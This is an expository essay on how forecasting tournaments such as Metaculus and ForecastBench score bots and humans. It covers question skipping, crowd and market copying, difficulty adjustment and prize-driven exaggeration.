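The organiser also needs a rule for questions that resolve before the snapshot. It would be a bad mistake to score the forecast that was standing when the question resolved. On a question that can resolve early only as Yes, the best opening forecast would then be near 100%, because the forecaster could replace it before the snapshot if the event hadn't happened. The organiser can avoid this by giving everybody a score of zero on any question that resolves before the snapshot.

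The Metaculus contests open to bots now cover most of the range of ways a score can treat time. Metaculus tells developers that its $7,500 Market Pulse tournament, unlike the main FutureEval ones, requires bots to update their forecasts continuously while a question is open. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* used a snapshot of forecasts from late on 17 January to rank entrants and divide $10,000. Forecasters could keep updating all year, but those updates counted only towards the site's leaderboards. Other organisers keep bots out. For example, the Metaculus rules for a 2025 policy contest with RAND use time-averaged scores and ban automation.

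| Contest | Which forecasts count | Bots | What good timing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup | All, by how long they stood | Allowed, no prizes | Enter at once, update within the hour |
| Market Pulse | Bots must keep them current | Allowed, with prizes | Update within the hour |
| FutureEval main tournaments | The one standing at the snapshot | Bots only | Run just before the snapshot |
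| ACX 2026 | The one standing on 17 January | Allowed, on a separate account | Submit on the last evening |
| RAND and Metaculus policy contest, 2025 | All, by how long they stood | Banned | Enter early, follow the news |

Of the five designs, ACX's best shows whether a bot has good judgment about the coming year. A bot that waits until the last evening to forecast gains a few days of news on questions that mostly have months to run, and after that its speed doesn't help. A high place in Market Pulse is better evidence that a bot can keep its forecasts up to date. That ability is also useful, but it is much easier to get by running the same model more often.

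## Checking whether it pays to skip questions

Forecasters who can choose when to answer can usually also choose whether to answer. Whether skipping a question helps them depends on how the platform combines their scores. If it averages them, answering another question helps only if the forecaster expects to do better on it than their average so far, so the best forecasters have reason to skip most questions. A platform that adds up scores instead gives them reason to answer nearly all questions, because answering helps whenever they expect to score better than zero.

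### Why an average rewards skipping

Suppose a bot has an average Brier score of 0.16 and knows that a question has a probability *q* of resolving Yes. Its best answer is *q*, but because the outcome is uncertain, its expected Brier score is still *q*(1 − *q*). This equals 0.16 when *q* is 20% or 80% and is higher (worse) in between, peaking at 0.25 when *q* is 50%. To protect its average, the bot should therefore skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even though it knows that probability exactly. If it has answered 50 questions and then forecasts a coin flip, its expected average worsens from 0.16 to about 0.162, although nobody could have forecast the coin better.

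Sempere and Lawsen proved this for any average, and they also found a narrower range of forecasts that are certain to worsen the average. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, so any forecast between 40% and 60% scores worse than 0.16 whether the answer is Yes or No. For example, a forecast of 45% scores 0.20 if the answer is No and 0.30 if it is Yes.

Skipping questions also leads to more skipping, because as the bot's average improves, more questions would worsen it. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the bot knows them all. If it answers everything, it averages 0.167, so it should skip every question between 21% and 79%. That improves its average to 0.091, and now it should skip everything between 10% and 90%. Eventually it answers only questions that are practically settled. Requiring a minimum number of answers stops this process, but the bot will then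 meet the minimum with the easiest questions it can find.

A bot can decide which questions to skip with about one line of code, which compares *f*(1 − *f*) with its average before submitting a forecast *f*. Every forecast it submits is honest, so a check for false reports would find nothing. People skip questions too, sometimes for good reasons. Sempere and Lawsen quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help, which is sensible for someone with limited time. But a government that wants to know whether a ceasefire will hold needs forecasts on that question even if the honest forecast is 50%.

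### Relative scores and the case for a sum

Subtracting the crowd's Brier score removes much of the penalty for answering hard questions, since a coin flip is just as hard for the crowd. But a forecaster whose relative Brier score averages *r* still has an incentive to skip questions on which they expect a relative score above *r*.

This mostly discourages good forecasters from answering questions where the crowd is already confident. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, reporting 0% gets a relative score of −0.0025, or −0.005 on sites that add up both outcomes. (Sempere and Lawsen give −0.00125, which doesn't change the argument.) They observe that good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or better, so a perfect answer on this question would worsen their average. Sempere and Lawsen don't think this is always bad, because it may direct people to questions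 where they can add more.

A sum removes the problem. If a forecaster has a total of *S* and expects a relative score of *s* on the next question, the new total will be *S* + *s*, which is better whenever *s* is below zero. Their past record doesn't matter, so −0.0025 is a small gain for everybody. (Plain Brier scores wouldn't work here, because zero is a perfect score.)

Even if a platform sums scores across questions, forecasters who expect to do worse than the crowd on a question have reason to skip it, unless they can submit the crowd's forecast.

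### How Metaculus limited the role of luck

Metaculus has both kinds of leaderboard. Its Baseline Accuracy medals go to the forecasters with the highest total scores, and its Peer Accuracy medals are for people who prefer to concentrate on fewer questions. Metaculus first ranked forecasters for the Peer medals by a plain average of their Peer scores, but the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and got extremely lucky.

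A rough calculation shows why. The winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, GreeneiBot2, averaged +18.9 over 288 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. That implies a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. Suppose 1,000 forecasters of average skill have scores that vary this much, and their luck follows a bell curve. The luckiest will average about +50 if each forecaster answers four questions, but only about +6 if each answers 297.

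Metaculus then tried a hard threshold of 30 questions. All the winners had answered between 30 and 40, and when Metaculus moved the threshold, the top places went to whoever had just cleared the new one. Metaculus also disliked excluding someone who had missed the threshold by one question. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, still uses a hard threshold. It ranks users by their average error once they have made 10 numeric forecasts across five studies. Judging by Metaculus' evidence, luck probably plays a large part in who leads a ranking like that.

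Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 to the record of anyone with fewer than 40 answers, enough to bring the total to 40. The ranking score was therefore the sum of a forecaster's scores divided by 40, or by the number of answers if that was higher. A forecaster with 10 answers averaging +20 had a ranking score of 200/40, or 5.0, and another question worth +8 raised it to 208/40, or 5.2. But for a forecaster with 40 answers averaging +20, the same question lowered the ranking score from 20 to 808/41, or 19.7.

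That rule has changed. Since 2024, according to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus has divided the sum of a forecaster's Peer scores by the sum of their coverages, treating any total coverage below 30 as 30. This minimum applies to a forecaster who answers 20 questions with full coverage (a total of 20) or 50 with half coverage (a total of 25). The table shows how answering a question worth +8 changes the score of a forecaster who has averaged +20, with full coverage throughout.

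| Questions answered so far | Ranking score under the old rule | Ranking score under the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 → 5.2 | 6.7 → 6.9 |
| 30 | 15.0 → 15.2 | 20.0 → 19.6 |
| 40 | 20.0 → 19.7 | 20.0 → 19.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 → 19.9 | 20.0 → 19.9 |

The current rule still rewards skipping questions, and the reward now starts ten questions earlier. It did fix the penalty for joining a question late.

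To keep a high average, a strong forecaster should skip some questions on which the site could really use their help. Suppose everybody else says 60% and the forecaster believes 80%. If they are right, they can expect about 9 Peer points, which most people would consider very good but which would lower an average of +20. They would have to believe about 90% for the question to be worth answering. A bot's developer can estimate the bot's expected Peer scores quite well, either from its past scores in each category or, once the Community Prediction is visible, by comparing it with the bot's own forecast.

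Metaculus acknowledged that averaging scores may discourage strategic users from answering some questions. It floated the idea of letting forecasters choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question would count towards their Peer Accuracy. They couldn't change this choice later. The site would then get the forecasts that people now hold back, but forecasters would choose which questions count at least as selectively as before.

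### What sums reward instead

Adding up scores rewards forecasters for answering more questions. Under the Baseline score, an honest forecaster never expects a negative score, so it always makes sense to answer another question. A careful person who averages +40 on 200 questions gets 8,000 points, while a mediocre bot that averages +10 on 2,000 questions gets 20,000. Metaculus acknowledges this by describing the Baseline leaderboard as suited to people who like to predict everything. Rewarding effort this way made more sense before bots could answer thousands of questions with little effort.

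The bot tournaments rank bots by the sum of their Peer scores, so a bot gains by answering wherever it expects to beat the field. In spring 2026, winstonBot answered 137 of the 297 scored questions and finished 21st, and futuresearch answered 51 and finished 41st. Both had averages that would have put them in the top five. To match GreeneiBot2's total of 5,442 points, winstonBot would have needed to average about +40 per question and futuresearch about +107.

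Metaculus accepts this because a high average is more likely to be luck when a bot has answered few questions. If futuresearch's scores varied as much as GreeneiBot2's, the 95% margin of error on its average would be about 9 points either way, compared with less than 4 for a bot that answered every question. A merely decent bot could then easily have got futuresearch's average.

That is a good reason not to give futuresearch the first prize, but 41st place is still not a good estimate of its skill, because summing scores counts missing evidence as average performance. Bots can also miss questions because they joined late or crashed, and in those cases the ranking partly measures reliability.

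The choice between a sum and an average also affects the main comparison with humans. In a ranking by summed scores over the 99 questions that both groups answered, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that spring. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in that ranking because it had answered only 71 of the questions, but its average score of +23.2 was higher than those of six Pros. By average, at most four Pros beat every bot. Preseen-Chestnut's confidence interval runs from 11.2 to 35.1, so this doesn't show that it was better than those six. But the claim that nine Pros beat every bot depends heavily on counting Preseen-Chestnut's 28 missing answers as zeros.

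### Adjusting for difficulty

A sum of scores is useless for comparing a model released this month with one that has been answering questions for two years. The alternative is to estimate how hard each question was and correct for it. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that ordinary scores give a forecast the same credit whether a game is between the best and worst teams in a league or between two evenly matched ones. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes corrections ranging from z-scores, which measure how far a forecaster is from the average on each question, to item response models, which come from educational testing.

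ForecastBench uses two-way fixed effects for the questions it generates from data series. The method assumes that each Brier score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some noise, and it finds the numbers that fit all the scores best. Take two bots and three questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 0.04 | 0.14 | no answer | 0.09 |
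| Bot B | no answer | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Bot A has the better average, but bot B did better by 0.04 on the only question that both answered. Judging by bot A's scores, question 2 was 0.10 harder than question 1, and judging by bot B's, question 3 was 0.10 harder than question 2. The question effects are therefore −0.10, 0 and +0.10. After subtracting them, bot A scores 0.14 on each question it answered and bot B scores 0.10, so bot B ranks ahead.

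The result depends on one shared question, and larger comparisons can have the same weakness. Bastani and colleagues warn that their ranking becomes less certain as forecasters share fewer questions. In their 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered questions from different periods and had none in common, so they could be compared only through other models that had answered questions from both periods. Metaculus deals with the same problem on its model leaderboard by comparing models in pairs and converting the differences between their log scores into a single skill score for each model.

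ForecastBench uses a simpler adjustment for market questions on its tournament leaderboard, subtracting the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's own squared error. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Dominus summarises, the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order of skill, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

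### Filling the gaps

ForecastBench averages the adjusted scores, so it still needs its 95% coverage rule and still has to enter 50% for missing answers. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to scoring software, calls filling in missing answers imputation.

Filling in skipped questions with 50% removes any benefit from skipping. The filled-in forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, while an honest forecast of *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is lower, and therefore better, by (*q* − 0.5)². Answering therefore improves the expected score unless *q* is exactly 0.5, when it makes no difference. Difficulty adjustment doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores.

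A system that misses questions by accident can be penalized heavily. If it crashes and misses 5% of its questions, each with a 5% chance of Yes, its average score worsens by about 0.010, half of the 0.02 gap that Bastani and colleagues found between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Filling the gaps with the market price would reduce the penalty, but it would also give systems the market's accuracy on questions they hadn't answered.

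### Whether adjustment is enough without a coverage rule

On market questions, the adjusted score is a relative Brier score with the market as the crowd, so the rule for relative scores applies to its average. A forecaster could improve that average by skipping the questions where their advantage over the market was smallest, if they could identify those questions in advance.

In August 2026, Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench. For each 1-unit rise in the market's Brier score between questions, the average forecaster's score rose by only 0.674. This figure, called the pass-through, would be 1 if the adjustment were neutral. Forecasters did relatively better on the questions that the market got most wrong.

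Nobody can exploit all of that, because part of it comes from surprises. Suppose the market's forecast is 5%, which is correct, and a less informed bot forecasts 15%. If the event happens, the market scores 0.90 and the bot scores 0.72, so the bot appears to do well on a hard question. But the bot couldn't have known beforehand that the question would be hard, and on average it does worse than the market.

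Dominus's second test avoids this problem by sorting questions by how far the market price was from 50%, which anyone can see in advance. The average forecaster still did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%, though for most entries this meant losing by less, since 442 of the 527 did significantly worse than the market. The gap in relative performance between the groups closest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries.

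Adjusting for difficulty therefore makes the incentive to skip questions much smaller and reverses its direction. Under plain Brier scores, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities expects to do about 0.20 better on a 5% question than on a 50% one, and should avoid the uncertain questions. Under adjusted scores, the typical forecaster should avoid the near-certain ones, for a much smaller gain. If a strong entry had equal numbers of questions from the two extreme groups and dropped the near-certain half, its average would improve by about 0.0065, which is more than a third of the superforecasters' 0.0173 margin over the market. ForecastBench's 95% rule prevents this, but entrants could do it on a leaderboard that adjusted for difficulty and let them choose their questions.

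Different question sets could also distort the comparison with humans, even if no one tries to exploit them. The superforecasters' score comes from 57 resolved market questions in a single round, while some AI systems have answered more than 3,000. Dominus reweighted the human results to match the full pool, using the profile of the 90 strongest entries, and the humans' margin rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The mix of questions had hurt the humans slightly, but not nearly enough to change the result.

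## Checking what copying the crowd earns

A bot with no information about a question can still expect to outscore the average entrant by submitting the crowd's forecast, if that forecast is visible. This takes a few lines of code, and on a platform that adds up scores, the bot can accumulate points by repeating it on every question with a visible crowd forecast or market price.

### Why copying pays

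Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and a copier submits their mean, 70%.

| | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score of the three | 0.1167 | 0.5167 |
| Copier's Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Copier's advantage | 0.0267 | 0.0267 |
| Copier's Peer score | +2.8 | +19.6 |

The copier beats the average Brier score by 0.0267 whatever the outcome. This is the variance of the three forecasts, or their average squared distance from the mean. If each forecast is the mean *m* plus a deviation *d*, its Brier score for outcome *o* is (*m* − *o*)² + 2*d*(*m* − *o*) + *d*². The deviations add up to zero, so the middle term averages to zero across the forecasters, and the average score is the copier's score plus the variance. The copier gets this advantage without knowing anything about the question, even if the crowd is wrong.

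More generally, the Brier score is convex (its graph curves upwards), so the score of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual scores (Jensen's inequality). Lower Brier scores are better, so a copier who submits the average forecast does at least as well as the forecasters do on average. The same holds for the log score, which curves downwards but where higher is better. In Peer points, the copier's gain depends on the outcome. A copier who can see the individual forecasts can remove that uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. In this example, that gives a forecast of 73.4%, which earns 7.6 Peer points whichever way the question resolves.

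Copying gives a bigger advantage when people disagree more. If the three had said 65%, 70% and 75%, the copier's advantage would have been only 0.0017. But small gains add up over many questions and can look like great skill. If everyone in a large field were equally likely to say 50%, 70% or 90% on each question, and the true probability were always 70%, a copier who always said 70% would have a better Brier score than about 96% of the field after 100 questions.

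The guarantee is weaker for a median, which is what Metaculus publishes. If the forecasts are 50%, 50% and 95%, someone who copies the median loses 21 Peer points on a Yes and gains 77 on a No. Copying the median can therefore lose points on a single question, but it still gains points on average if the median is a good forecast. On Good Judgment Open's older formula, which subtracts the median forecaster's Brier score, copying the median earns almost exactly zero, which is still better than a typical noisy forecaster can expect.

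Metaculus says its Community Prediction has a positive Peer score because it is less noisy and less biased than most forecasters and updates more often. A bot that copies it every few minutes gets all three advantages, including the reward that time-averaged scores give for updating quickly.

### When the crowd's number is the honest answer

A bot can copy the crowd and still report what it believes. Suppose a bot estimates 50% from its own research, but a crowd of well-informed people forecasts 70%. If the bot has no reason to think it knows something they don't, it should believe 70% after seeing their forecast. Reporting 50% would then worsen its expected Brier score by 0.04. A proper score therefore works as intended when it rewards the copied forecast, but the resulting score isn't evidence of the bot's own skill.

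Most entrants fall somewhere between copying and independent work, and their scores can be just as misleading. Suppose a fourth entrant joins the earlier three, who forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and correctly believes the probability is 75%. Submitting 75% earns an expected 7.6 Peer points. Submitting the crowd's 70% would have earned 7.0, so the entrant's own insight adds only 0.6 points.

People disagree about whether copying is a problem for a platform. The case against copying is that it adds no information to the crowd's forecast and makes that forecast slower to change. Suppose half of a crowd copies its mean, and news moves everyone else from 60% to 90%. The mean rises only to 75%. When the copiers update to 75%, it rises to 82.5%, and so on. If the copiers follow the median instead and make up more than half the crowd, the median stays at 60% however far the others move, because the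 copiers keep submitting 60%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but that doesn't help if the copiers are bots that resubmit every hour.

On the other hand, someone who starts from the crowd's forecast and improves it slightly is doing something useful. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this with a forecasting system built on language models. On questions from liquid markets, where enough people trade to keep prices accurate, the system did slightly worse than the market price. But a mixture that gave the system about a third of the weight did better than either alone. With a price of 60% and a system forecast of 75%, such a mixture would say 65%. (On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system beat the price, adding the price didn't help.)

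I don't think organisers should adopt a rule that punishes those adjustments, but accuracy alone is a poor way to tell who is making them.

 

Suppose the market price has an average Brier score of 0.077, an independent bot has 0.100, and their forecasts typically differ by 30 percentage points. A bot that copies the price would rank well above the independent bot. But the independent bot is more useful to someone who can already see the price, because averaging its forecasts with the price improves the score to 0.066. Averaging the copier's forecasts with the price leaves the score at 0.077.

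### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Metaculus acknowledges that forecasters could get decent scores just by copying the Community Prediction at all times. To prevent this, it hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions. But when scores are averaged over time, this mostly delays the copying. If copying earns a score of 8 Peer points at any moment, and Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for the first 3 days of a 30-day question, a forecaster who starts copying on day 4 still gets 7.2 points.

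Metaculus can also make the hidden period count for more of a forecaster's coverage. If it counts for 50%, anyone who waits for the reveal gets at most 50% coverage on the question, however short the hidden period was. This was a deterrent to waiting under the tournament formula that Metaculus replaced in March 2024, because that formula multiplied a forecaster's result by their coverage. The current formula adds up Peer scores and has no separate factor for coverage.

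A spot score taken when the crowd's forecast is revealed works much better, because forecasters see the crowd's forecast too late to use it. In its 2024 bot tournament, Metaculus opened each question for 24 hours, hid the Community Prediction throughout, and scored only each bot's forecast at the close. Metaculus also hides the Pro Forecasters' answers from the bots when it compares the two groups.

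Hiding the crowd's forecast makes these sites less useful, because people visit them to see current probabilities. Hiding it for a day does little harm. But if an organiser hid it for the whole of a two-month question, the public wouldn't see the forecast until it no longer mattered, and forecasters couldn't correct the crowd's mistakes.

A platform also can't hide what other sites publish. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A bot with a search tool can look up the price for the same event or a similar one. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes good evidence of this from a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices,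 among its starting points. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

A model may copy the crowd even if its developer didn't ask it to. Bastani and colleagues point out that capable models could find relevant markets by themselves, even when their prompts don't include a market price. Turning off search doesn't fully solve the problem, because old forecasts may be in a model's training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on the question and explaining their reasoning since May 2023.

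Organisers can also leak forecasts on their own sites. Some questions in Metaculus' 2024 bot tournament came from its Quarterly Cup for humans. When questions are reused like this, the organiser has to hide the crowd's forecast on the original question too. If entrants post their reasoning while a question is open, a rival bot can average the probabilities in their comments to get something close to the hidden crowd forecast. The organiser could prevent this by publishing comments only after the question closes.

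### What a copier would score on ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives its tournament entrants the price or crowd forecast for each market question, taken from the day the software built the question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. According to Bastani and colleagues, teams may also give their models any other information they choose. So an entrant who copies the price, or looks up a newer one, isn't breaking any rule.

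The adjusted market score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the due date. ForecastBench adds a constant to this score, *C*, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. It then averages the results and converts the average into the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average).

Anyone who submits the due-date price gets exactly the market's Brier score on every question, so the subtraction leaves zero and the average is *C*. On 11 August 2026, *C* was 0.076935, so this copier would have scored 100 × (1 − √0.076935), or 72.26.

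But the price in the question set is ten days older, so it is a little less accurate. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved questions and found average Brier scores of 0.0843 for the older and 0.0767 for the newer. Copying the older price adds a penalty of 0.0076, which lowers the index to 70.93. The table compares both copiers with the two strongest entries. Cassi AI is a forecasting company whose system led the tournament leaderboard that summer.

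| Forecast | Average Brier score relative to the due-date price | After adding *C* | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the price shown | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.93 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.26 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's entry of May 2026 | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

Dominus is a pseudonym, so the method is worth checking against other documents. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the displayed prices are typically ten days old. Kučinskas and colleagues give the same formula for the index. Citing the Institute's methodology, Murphy (2026) gives the full adjusted score formula in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, and this formula matches the one Dominus used. Both copier scores can be calculated from these formulas and the published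 averages.

The copier's score has to be recalculated for each date because *C* changes as questions resolve. On 9 April 2026, copying the due-date price would have scored 76.31. By August the question pool had become harder, and *C* had risen by 36.9%. That rise lowered the superforecasters' published index from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their score relative to the market hadn't changed. Someone comparing the two index values might easily conclude that the forecasters had got worse.

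### How many entries beat the price

Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, by repeatedly resampling the questions to estimate how much luck could have changed each entry's average. Because some entries will look good or bad by chance in so many tests, Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

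The test scores these 442 against the price on the due date, which is later than the price they were given. It therefore doesn't quite show that they were worse than the price they were given, which is how Dominus describes them. A perfect copy of the price in the question set would score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price on average, and with enough questions it too could count as significantly worse. The published leaderboard allows a fairer comparison, although it doesn't account for luck. Of its 273 entries, 204 scored no higher than the 70.93 that copying the displayed price would have earned, and 239 scored no higher than 72.26.

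Without the correction, Cassi's entry from May 2026 (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017) beat the market. Another 88 entries were statistically indistinguishable from the market price. Among 90 entries with no real advantage, about two would look this good by luck. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out for its high position on the same leaderboard.

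Murphy's much smaller study found a similar result. On 200 market questions from late 2025, Murphy's own system beat the crowd's price by 2.3 index points. On 100 questions each, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.9 points below the crowd's price, and a system called Foresight-32B scored 0.6 points below it. None of these differences was statistically significant. An AI system may still be able to beat the market, since 200 questions are too few to detect a small advantage.

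The best evidence of how much the price helps is an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. The median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. But 68.1 is below the 70.93 for submitting the price unchanged, so on average the models made the price worse by adjusting it.

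These were plain models without search tools, but more elaborate systems haven't always done much better. On the leaderboard of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.6 on market questions with a single prompt that included the crowd's forecast. Cassi's system, which searched for news and combined several models, scored 75.8. Both scored below the 76.31 that copying the due-date price would have earned earlier that month.

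### What resemblance to a price can show

Many entries stay very close to the market price. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from an anonymous entry called red-lizard were within half a percentage point of the price, as were 58% of blue-turtle's and 47% of green-plant's. All three entries were in the top 30. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99.

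These figures don't show how anyone made their forecasts. About half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If the price of a very unlikely event is 1%, a careful forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too. Correlations are even less informative, because a few obvious differences between likely and unlikely events can dominate them. If prices have a standard deviation of 35 points across questions, and a forecaster typically differs from them by 5 points in either direction, the correlation would still be about 0.99.

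The evidence of copying is stronger for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. More tellingly, it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They also pointed out that the model could have looked up a newer price, which would have been better than copying the one in its prompt.

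The superforecasters were also shown the market price on all 90 market questions in their set. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That forecaster would get the same score whether they thought hard about the question before agreeing with the market or didn't think about it at all.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The Institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events. It was more cautious about the overall comparison. Its test of equal accuracy there gave Cassi a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and it said the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

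Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, published *Not So Fast* about a week later. Besides criticizing the age of the human forecasts, it objected that the forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. It also argued that some of the market questions didn't need much judgment. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help answer.

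Good Judgment cited the 0.994 correlation and objected that the Institute's new post didn't mention it. It wrote that whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just aggregating market prices "remains entirely unexplored". In an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), it had suspected other entrants of looking up live prices when they submitted.

The 0.994 figure is about GPT-4.5 and isn't evidence about Cassi's system, but the suspicion that leading entrants use prices is correct. Murphy reports that the three systems in the April comparison, from Cassi, xAI and Lightning Rod Labs, all had the crowd's forecast in their prompts, so they were informed by the market, as the superforecasters were. Copying alone can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, since even copying the due-date price would have scored only 72.26, although luck might explain part of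 the difference.

The Institute itself had called copying a shortcut that reveals little about a model's abilities in 2025. It subtracts the market's full score so that nobody can rank above the market without outperforming it. It also keeps a separate leaderboard for models that don't receive the market price, though it told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

Before this dispute began, Paleka and colleagues had warned that if a model can retrieve human forecasts, a claim that it matches human forecasters may be circular, because the model may be repeating them. They named ForecastBench as a benchmark where this could affect how people interpret the scores. They proposed openly giving models the market data and measuring how much they outperform the crowd, which is close to what the adjusted market score now measures.

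Subtracting the market's score doesn't stop copiers from ranking well, however. When everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this in 25 ForecastBench rounds. The subtraction helps only if readers know what score a copier would get, and Dominus recommends marking that score with a line on the leaderboard.

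Vaticinus also estimated what forecasters add to the price by measuring how much combining a forecast with the price improves the log score over the price alone. On the scale of Peer points, language models added about 0.1 points on average, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters added about 9. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems itself, and the human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The measure is also far too noisy to rank individual systems. When Vaticinus split the questions into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a reliability of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

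Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* proposes a better comparison, in which humans and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time with the same information. Metaculus' seasonal contest between Pros and bots comes fairly close to this, and Wilson found a statistical tie there in summer 2026. Good Judgment replies that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters and don't use the same team-based process.

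On market questions, forecasters have the same information only if they see the same price. The superforecasters' question set showed a price that was ten days old, and it isn't known how many of them looked up a newer one. An AI system can automatically look up the newer price for all 250 questions on the day it submits. Using the newer price improves the Brier score of a forecaster who copies the market by 0.0076, which is more than Cassi's 0.0047 lead over the superforecasters.

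## Checking whether prizes and rankings reward risk

A bot that copies the crowd reliably gets a decent score but seldom finishes first. First place usually goes to someone who disagreed with the crowd and turned out to be right. When only the top places win prizes, a forecaster may therefore do better with riskier forecasts, which lower their expected score but improve their chance of a very high one. A proper scoring rule can't prevent this, because it guarantees only that honest forecasts have the best score on average, and a prize for first place doesn't depend on the average.

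MacKay illustrates the general rule with a weather forecaster whose employer wants honest probabilities. To get them, the employer has to make the bonus proportional to the Brier score rather than pay it whenever the score passes some threshold. But most contests reward forecasters for passing a threshold, whether the reward is cash for the top three, a medal or a title. In 2021, for example, Good Judgment was choosing new superforecasters from the top 2% on Good Judgment Open.

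### Prizes for the top few

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two forecasters, one question and one prize. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%.

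*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses this kind of rivalry in general, with forecasters who want a good score but also want to beat one another. They should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This makes well-calibrated people look overconfident, but someone using their forecasts can correct for the exaggeration if they can tell how large it is.

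When both sides compete this way, knowledge can lose much of its value. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a contest between one forecaster who knows the probability and another who knows nothing. With a single question, the informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely answer and the uninformed one picks 0% or 100% by tossing a coin, so neither gives readers a useful probability. If the true probability is 30%, the uninformed forecaster wins 40% of the time.

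No scoring formula can fix this completely as long as the scores alone decide who wins. Witkowski and colleagues proved that if a contest picks its winner without any element of chance, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. With a fixed number of questions, there are only so many ways they can all turn out. A set of forecasts wins in some of these cases and loses in the rest, so there are only so many different collections of winning cases. But there are infinitely many sets of forecasts, so some of them must win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one has no reason to prefer it to another. (A lottery weighted by score avoids this problem.)

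Some people have won contests by exploiting this. Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions. He then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, also aimed to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. He estimated the value of a position by dividing its chance of being right by the number of competitors with similar views.

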